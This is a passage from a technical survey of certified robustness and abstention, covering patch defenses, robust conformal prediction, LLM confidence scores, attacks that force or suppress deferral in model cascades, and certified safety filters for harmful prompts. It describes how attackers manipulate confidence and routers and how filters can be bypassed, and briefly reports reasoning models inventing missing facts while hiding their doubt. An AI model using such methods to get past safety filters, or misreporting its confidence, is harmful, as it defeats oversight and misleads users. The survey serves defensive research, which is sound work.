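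At a perturbation size of 16/255, the certified share of the networks with several abstain classes is higher than their clean accuracy, because the certification condition also accepts an abstention on the unaltered image. Under β-CROWN, at least 3.4% of the images must therefore be certified even though the network abstains on them without any attack.

The certified share is therefore an upper limit on the robust accuracy with detection that the verifier proves, since that measure also requires a correct answer on the clean image. This weakens Tramèr's observation that certified detectors match certified classifiers at half the distance, which relies on the figures for one abstain class. The certificates bound wrong acceptances but not forced abstentions. Baharlouei and colleagues also do not separate abstentions from wrong labels on clean images, so the selective risk is unknown.

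One result is hard to reconcile with the table. At 8/255, PGD reportedly succeeded on 60.3% of images against a network with several abstain classes and almost the same clean accuracy as the network in the table. No attack can succeed on a certified image, so attacks on the table's network can succeed on at most 57.6% of images. Either these are different networks, or the two figures are based on different definitions of failure.

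### Alarms against adversarial patches

*CrossCert* (2024) defines two kinds of guarantee against adversarial patches, which alter one small block of an image. Certified recovery guarantees that the label stays the same whatever the patch contains. Certified detection allows the system to raise an alarm instead of answering.

*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) moves a mask across the image and classifies the result at each position. The mask is slightly larger than the patch, so some positions hide the patch completely, and the attacker cannot influence the labels there. The defense raises an alarm when a cluster of neighboring positions produces the same label and that label differs from the majority label.

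PatchGuard++ uses a simpler rule, which *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) states formally. The system raises an alarm if any masked version of the image gets, with confidence above a threshold τ, a different label from the unmasked image. It certifies a clean image if every masked version gets the true label with confidence above τ.

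Suppose a patch causes the network to mislabel a certified image. At least one mask hides the patch, so the masked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask. The network gives this masked image the true label with confidence above τ, which disagrees with the wrong label and triggers the alarm. Raising τ reduces false alarms but also reduces the number of certified images.

These certificates bound only wrong acceptances. *PatchCleanser* (2021) points out that an attacker can force Minority Reports to abstain every time. PatchCleanser recovers the label without abstaining, so its certificates rule out both wrong labels and forced abstentions. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the pixels and the same masks for both methods, Minority Reports certified up to 74.3% of images and PatchCleanser about 60%. However, when both had a clean accuracy of about 84%, Minority Reports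 also certified only about 60%. Its higher rate seems to come from allowing more false alarms, and at equal clean accuracy recovery gives the stronger guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) likewise objects that certified detection uses its fallback too often.

PatchGuard++ cannot certify an image if even one masked version gets a wrong label. *PatchCensor* (2021) guarantees an alarm only when a patch changes the label, so an image that the network already mislabels may keep its wrong label without an alarm. Zhou and colleagues' HiCert removes both limitations. It certifies an image if the network has low confidence in every wrong label it gives to a masked version, and raises an alarm if any masked version has low confidence or gets a different label from the unmasked image. An attacked image could therefore get a wrong label without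 an alarm only if every masked version got that label with high confidence, including the version that hides the patch. This cannot happen for a certified image, because that version is identical to a masked version of the clean image, where any wrong label has low confidence.

For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the gap between clean and certified accuracy was 0.1 percentage points with HiCert, compared with 9.1 with the best earlier method. But any image with a wrongly labeled masked version triggers HiCert's alarm even without a patch. The additional certificates for such images prevent wrong acceptances but don't give the user any more answers. If an alarm counts as an abstention, these images are still failures under robust error with detection.

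Certified rates are measured on clean test images, but a deployed system may receive images that already contain a patch. *MRCert* (2026) addresses certificates for the received image. If the recovered label would stay the same under every patch on that image, it must also be the label recovered from the clean original, because one of those patches would restore the original pixels. A system could abstain whenever this check fails. According to *MRCert*, existing defenses either cannot issue such certificates for patched images or are less accurate on clean ones.

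### Sets of labels with guaranteed coverage

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels. A system can treat a set with one label as an answer and a larger set as an abstention, sending the input to a person.

To build the sets, the defender computes the score of the true label, such as its softmax probability, on n held-out examples. For a target error rate α, the cutoff q is the α(n + 1)-th lowest score. With 999 examples and α = 10%, q is the 100th lowest score. The set C(x) contains every label that scores at least q. If new inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out examples, C(x) contains the true label y with probability at least 1 − α.

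An attacker can lower the true label's score until it drops out of the set. Robust conformal prediction therefore aims for

probability that C(x′) contains y ≥ 1 − α, for any choice of x′ in B(x, ε).

The usual method builds a robust set from every label whose score could have been at least q before the attack. This set contains every label in the ordinary set for the clean input, so the original guarantee still holds.

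With randomized smoothing, an attack changes Φ⁻¹ of a label's average score by at most ε/σ. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes how to adjust the cutoff by this amount. If the cutoff is q = 0.3, with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, it falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.3) − 0.5) ≈ 0.15. An image with average scores of 0.60, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.03 then has one label in its ordinary set but three in its robust set. The defender does not know which inputs are altered, so clean inputs get the larger sets too.

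The guarantee limits wrong acceptances only as a share of all inputs, so if α = 10% and one input in five gets a single label, half of those labels could be wrong. The guarantee does not limit abstentions, because a set with every label always contains the true one.

Gendler and colleagues introduced the smoothed version, RSCP, in 2021, but Yan and colleagues later found its guarantee invalid. The proof assumed exact average scores, while the method estimates them from a finite number of noisy copies. Yan and colleagues' correction, RSCP+, accounts for the sampling error, but *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that it often produces trivial sets. That paper instead uses a neural network verifier to bound the scores. This removes the sampling error and works for any distance the verifier supports, but loose bounds make the sets larger.

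More recent work reduces the computation needed for smoothing. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) extends the approach to other kinds of noise, including random flips of binary features, and measures how conservative it is by average set size. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) needs just one noisy copy of each input. It calibrates for higher coverage on noisy clean inputs so that average coverage stays high enough under attack, but it doesn't guarantee that an attacked input stays covered whenever the clean one was. For 90% coverage at ε/σ = 0.5, the calibration must aim for about 96%, since Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5) ≈ 0.96. The noise must be fresh for each input, because an attacker who knew it in advance could break the guarantee.

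*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* applies the same idea to certificates for a single label. The system uses a test that takes little compute to decide whether to trust a prediction, and abstains if the prediction fails. Calibration limits how often the system accepts a prediction that the attack has changed, averaged over all inputs. The table compares this method with ordinary smoothing on ImageNet, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14 and a 5% limit on that rate.

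| Method | Predictions accepted | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it fails | 72.4% | 829 |

The test that needs less computation rejects 14% more of the images when used alone. The guarantee does not cover predictions that were wrong before the attack. It also does not hold separately for each image or class, so an attacker who can choose which clean images to alter may exceed the 5% limit.

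In some applications, the attacker can change only certain features. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) uses this restriction to detect attacks on computer networks. If the scores depend only on features that the attacker cannot change, the attack does not change the scores, and the ordinary coverage guarantee holds without a correction for ε. But the method has to identify these features from data, and the guarantee no longer applies if it includes one that the attacker controls.

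## Experiments on language models that abstain or defer by confidence

Choosing a confidence score is harder for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier outputs one probability per label, while a language model outputs a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes, and the same answer can be worded in many ways. Researchers have therefore proposed many scores, and *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 of them.

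Some scores come straight from the token probabilities. For a multiple-choice question, the score can be the probability of the letter that the model picks. For a longer answer of N tokens, a common score is the geometric mean of their probabilities,

exp( (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N ),

also known as the inverse perplexity. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is 0.71. Their plain product is 0.36, and it would be a poor score because longer answers would almost always score lower.

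Other scores need only the model's text. The operator can sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they agree, or ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. An operator with access to the model's activations can also train a small classifier on them, as in the earlier tests of vision-language models. Alternatively, the operator can use no score and let the model abstain by replying "I don't know".

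A threshold on any of these scores can fail without an attacker if the questions change. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a target share of wrong answers, then measured the gap between the target and the share caught on new questions, averaged over all targets. They tested Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on trivia. When the score came from asking the model whether its own answer was true, the gap was 3.5 percentage points with a threshold set on other trivia questions and 25.5 points with one set on math problems. For semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread, the gap was 3.5 points with the trivia threshold and 7.3 with the math threshold. For stated confidence, it was 17 points even with a trivia threshold, probably because models tend to state the same few round numbers.

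### Abstention without an attacker

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models abstain when they should. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions without a definite answer. Some rest on a false premise, and others lack a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses doubt or points out the problem. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

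The 20 models did almost perfectly on one set of questions about things nobody knows, but almost never abstained on one set of medical questions. Model size hardly mattered, and Llama 3.1 abstained about equally well with 8 billion parameters and with 405 billion. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained correctly 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. When the researchers deleted the context from math problems, the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. They sometimes expressed doubt while reasoning but left it out of the final answer. Instructions that described when to abstain helped models with and without reasoning training.

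These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones. The test also differs from an attack within a perturbation budget, where the usual threat model assumes that the right answer stays the same. Here, deleting a necessary detail makes abstention the right response.

### From internal confidence to abstention

If a model decides for itself when to abstain, an attacker needs to know what drives that decision. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability of its chosen answer, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

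The confidence from the first round predicted abstention in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty or its wording. The fitted curve is roughly

probability of abstaining = 1 / (1 + e^((c − 77)/20)),

where c is the confidence in percent. GPT-4o abstained half the time at 77% confidence, about 73% of the time at 57%, and still about 27% of the time at 97%. The threshold is therefore soft. The model always chose its most probable option, so the softness reflects differences between questions that this score misses, not random choices.

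Such a soft threshold discards much of the information in the score. GPT-4o was wrong on 36.3% of the questions when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it answered 43.4% of them and got 30.9% of those wrong. On a separate set of questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, a hard threshold on a score with that AUROC would give an error rate of about 6% at the same coverage.

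To test whether confidence causes the decision, Kumaran and colleagues changed it inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They computed the average difference in internal activations between questions with high and low confidence, and added or subtracted it while the model processed new questions. Going from the strongest push down to the strongest push up had these effects:

| | Confidence pushed down | Confidence pushed up |
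|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 33.5% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy of answers | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 13.7% | 43.1% |

The last row follows from the other two. Accuracy among the answers fell by only 5.5 points, but the number of wrong answers tripled, and about half of the additional answers were wrong.

The paper attributes 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real answers. That analysis is close to circular because the model picks the option with the highest probability, so moving probability away from "abstain" has to reduce abstention. The researchers also chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the best answer and the abstention option, so the added activations may partly encode the choice to abstain. Confidence measured before the abstention option was added predicted later abstention in all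 four models in the main analysis, which is better evidence that confidence and abstention are linked.

Telling a model what confidence threshold to use gives the operator only loose control over when it abstains. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time, even when told to answer above 46%. Gemma 3 barely responded to the same instructions until the threshold reached 80%, and the researchers had to rephrase them. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions when free to do so.

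### Attacks on stated confidence

Many commercial models don't expose token probabilities, so an operator may have to rely on the confidence a model states. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) tried to lower this stated confidence using attacks in which the attacker saw only the model's replies. They attacked mainly Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, with smaller tests on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The test data were medical exam questions (MedMCQA), questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and yes-or-no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA).

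Some attacks altered each question by substituting synonyms, adding typos, or swapping and deleting words. Others added the same string of words to the system prompt (the operator's instructions to the model) for every question. The study compared four ways of asking for confidence. The table gives results for GPT-3.5 on 200 medical questions, under an attack that replaced, swapped or removed words.

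| How the model gives its confidence | Mean before | Mean after | Right answers that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| directly, with the answer | 93.7% | 92.3% | 31.7% |
| after reasoning step by step | 96.6% | 94.8% | 24.0% |
| for each step, then overall | 63.6% | 52.9% | 43.2% |
| averaged over several sampled answers | 97.0% | 94.9% | 34.1% |

Only the step-by-step ratings, which started low, fell substantially. In the other rows, the attack failed at its stated aim but changed many right answers while average confidence stayed above 92%, which is worse for a selective classifier. The percentages in the first row are consistent with 123 right answers, of which 39 changed. Confidence fell on only 29 of the 200 questions, so at least 10 of the newly wrong answers came with no loss of confidence and would have passed any threshold that accepted the original answers.

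The largest fall in average confidence was 29.5 points, for Llama-3-8B with step-by-step reasoning and a fixed string in the system prompt. The same attack changed all the answers that had been right, but the reported percentages imply that there were only 11 of these out of 200, fewer than guessing would normally produce. Random words related to confidence, chosen without optimization, changed 9 of the 11 and lowered average confidence by 1.3 points. The optimized string clearly affected confidence, but the changed answers are better evidence that the model was already unstable than that the attack was strong.

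Typical effects were smaller. Two of the rewording attacks lowered average confidence by 5.8 and 7.6 points across all settings for the two main models. On GPT-4o, the two attacks tested lowered average confidence by 4.8 and 6.6 points and changed 13% and 25% of the correct answers.

Obadinma and Zhu also tested models on an existing set of sentences altered to make models misjudge whether a text is positive or negative. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. This is a failure for an operator who relies on a threshold, because confidence should fall when the answers go wrong, though Obadinma and Zhu count it as robustness. Deleting most of the words in a question also lowered average confidence by less than 15 points, so stated confidence seems to depend only weakly on the question's content.

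The defenses mostly failed. One rephrased each prompt before it reached the model, and another, SmoothLLM, made random changes to it. Both often altered the model's confidence on unattacked prompts. With Llama-3-8B, SmoothLLM did so on 72% to 100% of them. Two filters meant to catch suspicious prompts let most of the attacked ones through.

GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B are several generations behind the models of late 2026, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models might resist small wording changes better and might state their confidence differently, so the percentages may not apply to them.

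### Forced deferral in cascades

*FORCED DEFERRAL* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, which attacked cascades using models from 2025 and 2026. In a cascade, a cheap, weak model answers first, and a stronger, more expensive model takes over when the weak model's confidence is below a threshold. The attacker is a user who wants the strong model to answer everything, at the provider's expense. The user asks a question about an image and alters the image so that the weak model's confidence drops.

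The attacker shrinks the image slightly and surrounds it with a patterned border 16 pixels wide, which the attacker can compute once and reuse on new images. The border covers about 14% of the area and is plainly visible, so it is not a small perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget. To compute it, the attacker needs token probabilities from the weak model or a similar one, but does not need to know which confidence score the cascade uses. The border makes the weak model's token probabilities more even, which tends to lower every score, while the picture inside it stays clear enough for the strong model.

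Liu and colleagues built cascades from two sizes of Gemma 4 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. The table gives the weak models' average scores on MMMU, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions about images.

| Confidence score | Gemma: clean | Gemma: attacked | Qwen: clean | Qwen: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability of the chosen letter | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| inverse perplexity of the whole reply | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
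| agreement among five sampled replies | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The agreement score is the average word overlap between pairs of replies, including each reply paired with itself, so it cannot fall below 0.20. With these self-pairs excluded, the overlap between Qwen's replies fell from 35% to 5%. Using agreement instead of token probabilities would therefore not have protected the cascade.

The thresholds were set on clean images, and the attack did not change them. At most settings, including those that would normally defer few queries, the cascade sent nearly every attacked query to the strong model. Blurring the images barely increased deferrals, and adding an instruction to the weak model to question its first choice increased them moderately. If the strong model cost ten times as much as the weak one, and the provider expected to defer 10% of queries, the attack would raise the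 average cost of a query from 2 units to 11.

The user also benefits. The next table shows the accuracy of the whole cascade when the letter's probability is the score and the threshold defers 10% of clean queries. The last column shows the accuracy with the model from the other family in place of the strong model.

| Weak model | Questions | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, other strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
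| Gemma | MMBench | 74.4% | 89.7% | 88.0% |
| Gemma | MMMU | 40.2% | 55.1% | 59.1% |
| Gemma | ScienceQA | 74.8% | 87.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen | MMBench | 80.2% | 88.9% | 90.6% |
| Qwen | MMMU | 42.0% | 59.7% | 56.7% |
| Qwen | ScienceQA | 88.4% | 94.9% | 87.6% |

The paper says that the attack improved accuracy in every case with the other strong model, but the bottom right figure is slightly below the clean cascade's. The MMBench results come from only 117 test questions, so they could easily be off by several points. Overall, the attack still clearly harms the provider by raising its bill, while the answers mostly get better.

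A border computed on MMBench also worked on the other two sets of questions. Reducing the number of colors in the image barely weakened the attack, and added noise helped only when the threshold was set to defer few queries. JPEG compression helped most, but it did not restore normal deferral.

The effect of forced deferral on the user depends on how the system handles low confidence. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) proposes a cascade with two confidence thresholds, φ and a lower threshold ξ. The system returns the weak model's answer if its confidence is above φ, passes the query to the next model if it is between ξ and φ, and abstains if it is below ξ. The idea is that a small model can often predict when a large one would also abstain, which saves the cost of querying the large one. Without an attacker, this cut costs by 13% and errors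 by 5% on average but increased abstentions by 4.1%, compared with letting only the last model abstain.

The second threshold would protect the provider's budget from forced deferral but could leave the user without an answer. An average letter probability of 0.04 would probably fall below any sensible ξ. The dishonest user would gain nothing, but someone who could alter other people's images could use the same border to deny them answers.

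### Raising confidence in a wrong answer

The attacks by Obadinma and Zhu and by Liu and colleagues both aim to lower confidence. An attack that raises confidence so that the system accepts a wrong answer is more dangerous. The clearest test on language models, by Khanmohammadi and colleagues and described earlier, used altered images. The evidence on attacks through text is thinner and mostly indirect.

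Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise stated confidence, but they expect them to be possible and to have less effect, since stated confidence is usually high already. That reasoning applies to averages, whereas the effectiveness of a threshold depends on the minority of answers with low confidence, where confidence has plenty of room to rise. In the same study, adding phrases that told the model to change its confidence caused very large shifts.

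Before each question, Bakman and colleagues added a few sentences telling Llama-3-8B to be confident and avoid hesitation, and they used an automated search to find a similar text for GPT-4o-mini. Typos and earlier conversation had little effect on how well most confidence scores ranked right answers above wrong ones. The instructions to be confident made the ranking worse, especially for scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Scores based on agreement among sampled answers were less affected, though the border attack on Gemma and Qwen shows that they can fail against an optimized image.

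The study did not count how many wrong answers would have passed a threshold, and this number cannot be inferred from the ranking, which stays the same if every score rises equally.

Attacks on text cascades provide another indirect test. In the cascades studied by Sun, Chen and Li (2026), a weak model answers first, and a separate small model usually decides whether that answer is good enough or the query should go to a strong model. *When Efficiency Backfires* describes an attack that adds text to the query, with one part meant to make the weak model answer badly and the other meant to manipulate the small model's decision. One possible goal is to keep the query from reaching the strong model, so that the weak model's bad answer stands. This is a wrong acceptance, although the score comes from a second model rather than the one that answered.

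Across nine question sets and 33 cascades, the attack's largest effects were an 84.6% drop in accuracy and, in other runs, a 148.9% increase in token use. The drop in accuracy includes both failures to defer, where the cascade accepted the weak model's wrong answer, and cases where it deferred but the added text misled the strong model too.

Sun, Chen and Li point out that such systems are already in commercial use. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, for example, uses a language model to choose between small models and GPT-5, and reportedly cuts costs by up to 60%. But the experiments with text and with forced deferral all used benchmark questions. They do not measure how often an attacker could get a wrong answer past the confidence threshold of a service with real users, where the operator may also limit repeated queries or watch for sudden changes in how many queries are deferred.

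## Whether certified guarantees carry over to language models

A certificate could rule out stronger attacks, which the experiments on language models cannot do. But the certificates for images depend on conditions that text only partly meets. They require a distance measure under which small changes preserve the right answer, a small perturbation budget, a fixed set of labels, a single output that means "abstain", and a model that uses little enough compute to run thousands of times per input.

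### What replaces each condition in text

Most certificates for text measure an attack by the number of words or tokens it inserts, deletes or replaces, regardless of meaning. Changing "clean" to either "spotless" or "dirty" counts as one edit. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies edit distance and calls it a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. A small perturbation to an image doesn't change its true label, but a small edit to a sentence can, so a certificate for text may guarantee that the model keeps an answer that has become wrong.

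A smaller budget doesn't solve this, because a single word can reverse the meaning and no edit is smaller than one token or character. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) took 50 short harmful requests and marked the smallest set of tokens in each whose removal would take away the harmful meaning. They estimated that, on average, an attacker could change only about two tokens and be sure of leaving the meaning in place. Yet the attacks on text cascades in the previous section added whole passages to the query. An edit budget can therefore allow changes in meaning and still be too small to cover a realistic attack.

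Multiple-choice questions keep the fixed set of labels. Free text needs a rule for which answers are acceptable and when two answers mean the same thing, and the certificate is only as reliable as that rule. Abstentions also need a rule, because a model can decline to answer in many ways. *AbstentionBench* and *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) both use a second model as a judge to recognize them. A certificate would then have to cover the model and the judge together, because a change to the question could alter the wording of a reply enough that the judge misclassifies it.

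Smoothing also has to change, because Gaussian noise cannot be added to words. Text versions delete, mask or replace random words, and the model has to run on every noisy copy. *Second Guess* (2026) already lists the many runs per question as a drawback of abstention methods that compare sampled answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues used a million noisy copies per prompt, which comes to 50 million runs for 50 prompts with one model and one kind of noise. But much smaller samples may be almost as good. When the researchers recalculated some of their results for 10,000 copies, the average certified size for masking fell only from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens.

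### The factor of two under edit distance

Tramèr's equivalence between detection and classification carries over almost unchanged to edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Edit distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, which is all the first half of the equivalence needs. A detector that withstands r edits therefore yields a slow classifier that withstands r/2 edits, rounded down. The search in the proof is finite for text but grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a text of 20 tokens has about two million neighbors within one edit and around two trillion within two.

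The reverse construction needs a text midway between the original and the altered one. Making the edits one at a time produces such a text, or one within half an edit of the middle. A classifier that is robust to s edits therefore yields a detector that is robust to 2s edits. The equivalence is exact for even budgets and off by one edit for odd ones, which is why it failed for "cat" and "car" with a budget of one letter. The classifier must also classify the midpoint correctly, even if that text is nonsense. If the attacker may send only grammatical sentences, a classifier that is robust to those might still fail at the midpoint, so the proof no longer works.

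An attacker who can only append text cannot remove words, so the distance is no longer symmetric and Tramèr's search can return the wrong label. Suppose a reviewer writes "I loved the trailer but hated the film", the attacker appends gibberish, and the detector abstains. A search for a nearby text that the detector accepts might stop at "I loved the trailer" and return "positive".

A different search avoids the problem by removing words from the end one at a time and returning the first label that the detector gives. If the detector is robust on the original review, it labels that review correctly, so the search never removes any of the original words. Every longer text it tries is the original plus part of the addition, and on these the detector either abstains or gives the right label. The resulting classifier withstands the same additions as the detector and needs only one extra run per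 added word. The option to abstain therefore brings no gain in robustness against appended text, not even a factor of two.

If the attacker may insert words anywhere, the gain in robustness from abstaining can be unlimited. Suppose the only clean inputs are "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", and the task is to say who was bitten. A detector that answers these two texts and abstains on all others withstands any number of insertions, because adding words cannot turn one three-word sentence into the other. But inserting two words can turn either sentence into "man bites dog bites man". A classifier that must always answer gives this text a single label, which is wrong for one of the two original sentences.

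These arguments apply directly to multiple-choice answers. With free text, turning a detector into a classifier requires only a rule for which answers are acceptable, because the classifier repeats an answer that the detector gave within its budget. Turning a classifier into a detector also requires a rule for when two answers are the same, because the new detector abstains if a nearby input gets a different answer. That rule must never match an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one, as a careless judge might do with "5 mg" and "5 mg per kilogram".

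### A deletion certificate for eight words

Deletion smoothing makes many copies of a text, deletes each word in each copy with a fixed probability, classifies the copies, and takes a majority vote. Suppose a classifier with two possible labels is given copies of the review "The hotel was clean and the staff friendly", made with a deletion rate of 80%, and it labels 90% of them "positive".

If the attacker replaces one word, 80% of the copies delete the replacement and are the same as they would have been for the original. The change can therefore affect at most 20% of the copies. Since 90% of the original's copies are positive, at least 70% are still positive after the replacement. If the attacker inserts a word, the 80% of copies that delete it are ordinary copies of the original, and 90% of those are positive, so at least 72% of all copies are positive. The same reasoning covers some other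 cases.

| Attacker's edits | Lowest possible share of "positive" |
|---|---|
| one word deleted | 87.5% |
| one word inserted | 72% |
| one word replaced | 70% |
| two words inserted | 57.6% |
| one word inserted, one replaced | 56% |
| two words replaced | 54% |
| three words replaced | 41.2% |

Every combination of two replacements leaves a majority for "positive", so the certified radius is two replacements. But two replacements can also produce "The hotel was dirty and the staff rude", which the classifier is therefore guaranteed to label positive. If a classifier labels both reviews correctly, its vote for "positive" on the original review can be at most 86%, which is enough to certify only one replacement.

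A 90% vote would also be hard to reach. The copies keep 1.6 words on average, and about 17% of them are empty. If the classifier labels an empty text negative, the positive share cannot exceed about 83%.

### Certified edits on longer texts

Longer texts can still be classified after a larger share of their words is deleted, and a higher deletion rate makes it possible to certify more replaced words. With two labels and a rate of 90%, no vote can certify more than six replacements, because 0.9⁷ is below one half. Huang and colleagues therefore raise the rate with the length of the text. In one of their settings, the rate is 90% for emails of up to about 230 words, and longer emails are cut to 23 words on average. For an email of 460 words, the rate is 95% and the limit is about 13 replacements.

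The proof is harder because inserting or deleting a word now changes the deletion rate for the whole text. Huang and colleagues group the noisy copies by how many words they keep, then assume that the label's votes come from the groups that the edit makes rarest. This gives a lower limit on the label's vote after the attack.

The table gives the average certified radius in edits for a fixed rate of 90%, for the rule above (AdaptDel), and for a version that searches for the best number of words to keep for each range of lengths (AdaptDel+). A wrong answer counts as a radius of zero. The base model is RoBERTa, a language model that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier. It is much smaller than current chatbots.

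| Task | Average words | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ | Accuracy, no smoothing | Accuracy, AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| star ratings (Yelp) | 134 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 69.3% | 56.2% |
| film reviews (IMDB) | 231 | 2.35 | 2.86 | 2.77 | 93.5% | 88.1% |
| spam (SpamAssassin) | 228 | 5.03 | 6.25 | 12.35 | 98.0% | 96.9% |
| unreliable news (LUN) | 270 | 4.94 | 5.65 | 10.69 | 99.2% | 95.1% |

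The radii are most useful for spam and news, where the evidence is spread over the whole text. A radius of twelve edits covers a few typos or swapped words in an email, but not an added paragraph, which a spammer can easily write. For star ratings, the average radius is less than one word. The paper also reports covering up to 30 orders of magnitude more texts, which sounds like a larger gain than it is because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by thousands or more.

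Each certificate took 5,000 runs of RoBERTa, or roughly two to four seconds on a data-center graphics processor. The system cannot abstain on doubtful texts. If the most common label differs between two batches of samples, the radius is zero, so close votes lower the average radius. The paper does not report how often this happens.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies smoothing to ChatGPT-3.5 through its public interface. The method uses a language model to rank the words by importance and keeps only the top ones. It hides random words and fills the gaps with synonyms, making 1,000 versions of each input. It groups the versions by meaning, keeps the largest group, and takes a majority vote over the chatbot's answers to the versions in that group. The reported average radius is 1.58 replaced words for film reviews (SST-2), 3.51 for news topics (AG News) and 1.16 for math problems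 (GSM8K). Without the grouping step, the figures are 1.51, 3.38 and 1.05.

These radii are not worst-case guarantees. The proof assumes that an altered word no longer matters once the method has hidden it, but a synonym from a thesaurus depends on the hidden word, so the attacker's choice can still affect the result. The bound also contains a factor for how often the answer changes when an altered word stays visible. Wang and colleagues estimate this factor from the vote on the clean input, assuming that the model's answer is independent of whether the altered words are visible. An attacker would choose words for which this assumption is false. The bound also doesn't cover the grouping step, where an attacker might change which group is largest. Finally, the radius applies to the shortened input, not to the text that the attacker edits.

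CluCERT abstains when the vote is too close, but the paper does not report how often this happens or how it counts these inputs in the average radius. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothed classifiers for a different purpose, argues that every input whose certification fails must count as an abstention, because leaving them out overstates the guarantee.

Even if the radii held, it would be strange to certify that a solver's answer to a math problem stays the same when one word is replaced. If that word is a number, replacing it usually changes the right answer, so a correct solver's answer should change too.

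### Keeping a harmful prompt flagged

A safety filter that flags harmful prompts resembles a selective classifier with a single decision, and a certificate that a flag persists resembles a certificate that an abstention persists. Chen, Wei and colleagues certify such filters, which they build by giving a language model special instructions. They mask each token of the prompt with probability β, or replace it with a random one, and measure the share p of noisy copies that the filter flags. If the attacker replaces d tokens, masking hides all of them in a share β^d of the copies, so the filter still flags at least

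p − (1 − β^d)

of the copies. With β = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, only 1% of the copies hide both. Even if the filter flagged every copy of the original, the bound guarantees no more than 1% after the attack.

The system can use such a weak guarantee only if its threshold for flagging a prompt is very low. The threshold was 0.0046%, or 46 flagged copies in a million. At that threshold, a filter based on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens under random replacement, close to the estimated 2.12 tokens that an attacker can change without removing the harmful meaning. In a test of six settings, raising the threshold to 10% reduced the average radius to zero. For masking, this follows from the formula, because with one replaced token, the guaranteed share of flagged copies reaches 10% only if the filter flags every copy of the original prompt.

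A threshold this low could also flag many harmless prompts. Chen, Wei and colleagues chose it using harmless prompts from another benchmark, but they note that this gives no independent estimate of the false alarm rate. Without that rate, we don't know how much the threshold reduces coverage.

To imitate attacks that add text, one experiment added padding to the end of each prompt and applied noise to everything after the tenth token. A filter based on Llama-3-8B then had an average certified radius of 6.41 tokens. This radius counts tokens replaced in the noisy region, so it doesn't cover a paragraph that the attacker inserts. On longer prompts, the radius falls short of the estimated number of tokens that could change without removing the meaning. When each request was repeated five times, the radius averaged 6.62 tokens, while that estimate rose to 14.6.

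*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, which certifies against added text without using noise. The method removes tokens from the prompt it receives, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt, and an attacker appends up to d tokens to it. Removing up to d tokens from the end, one at a time, must at some point restore the original prompt, so the method flags the altered prompt whatever tokens the attacker added.

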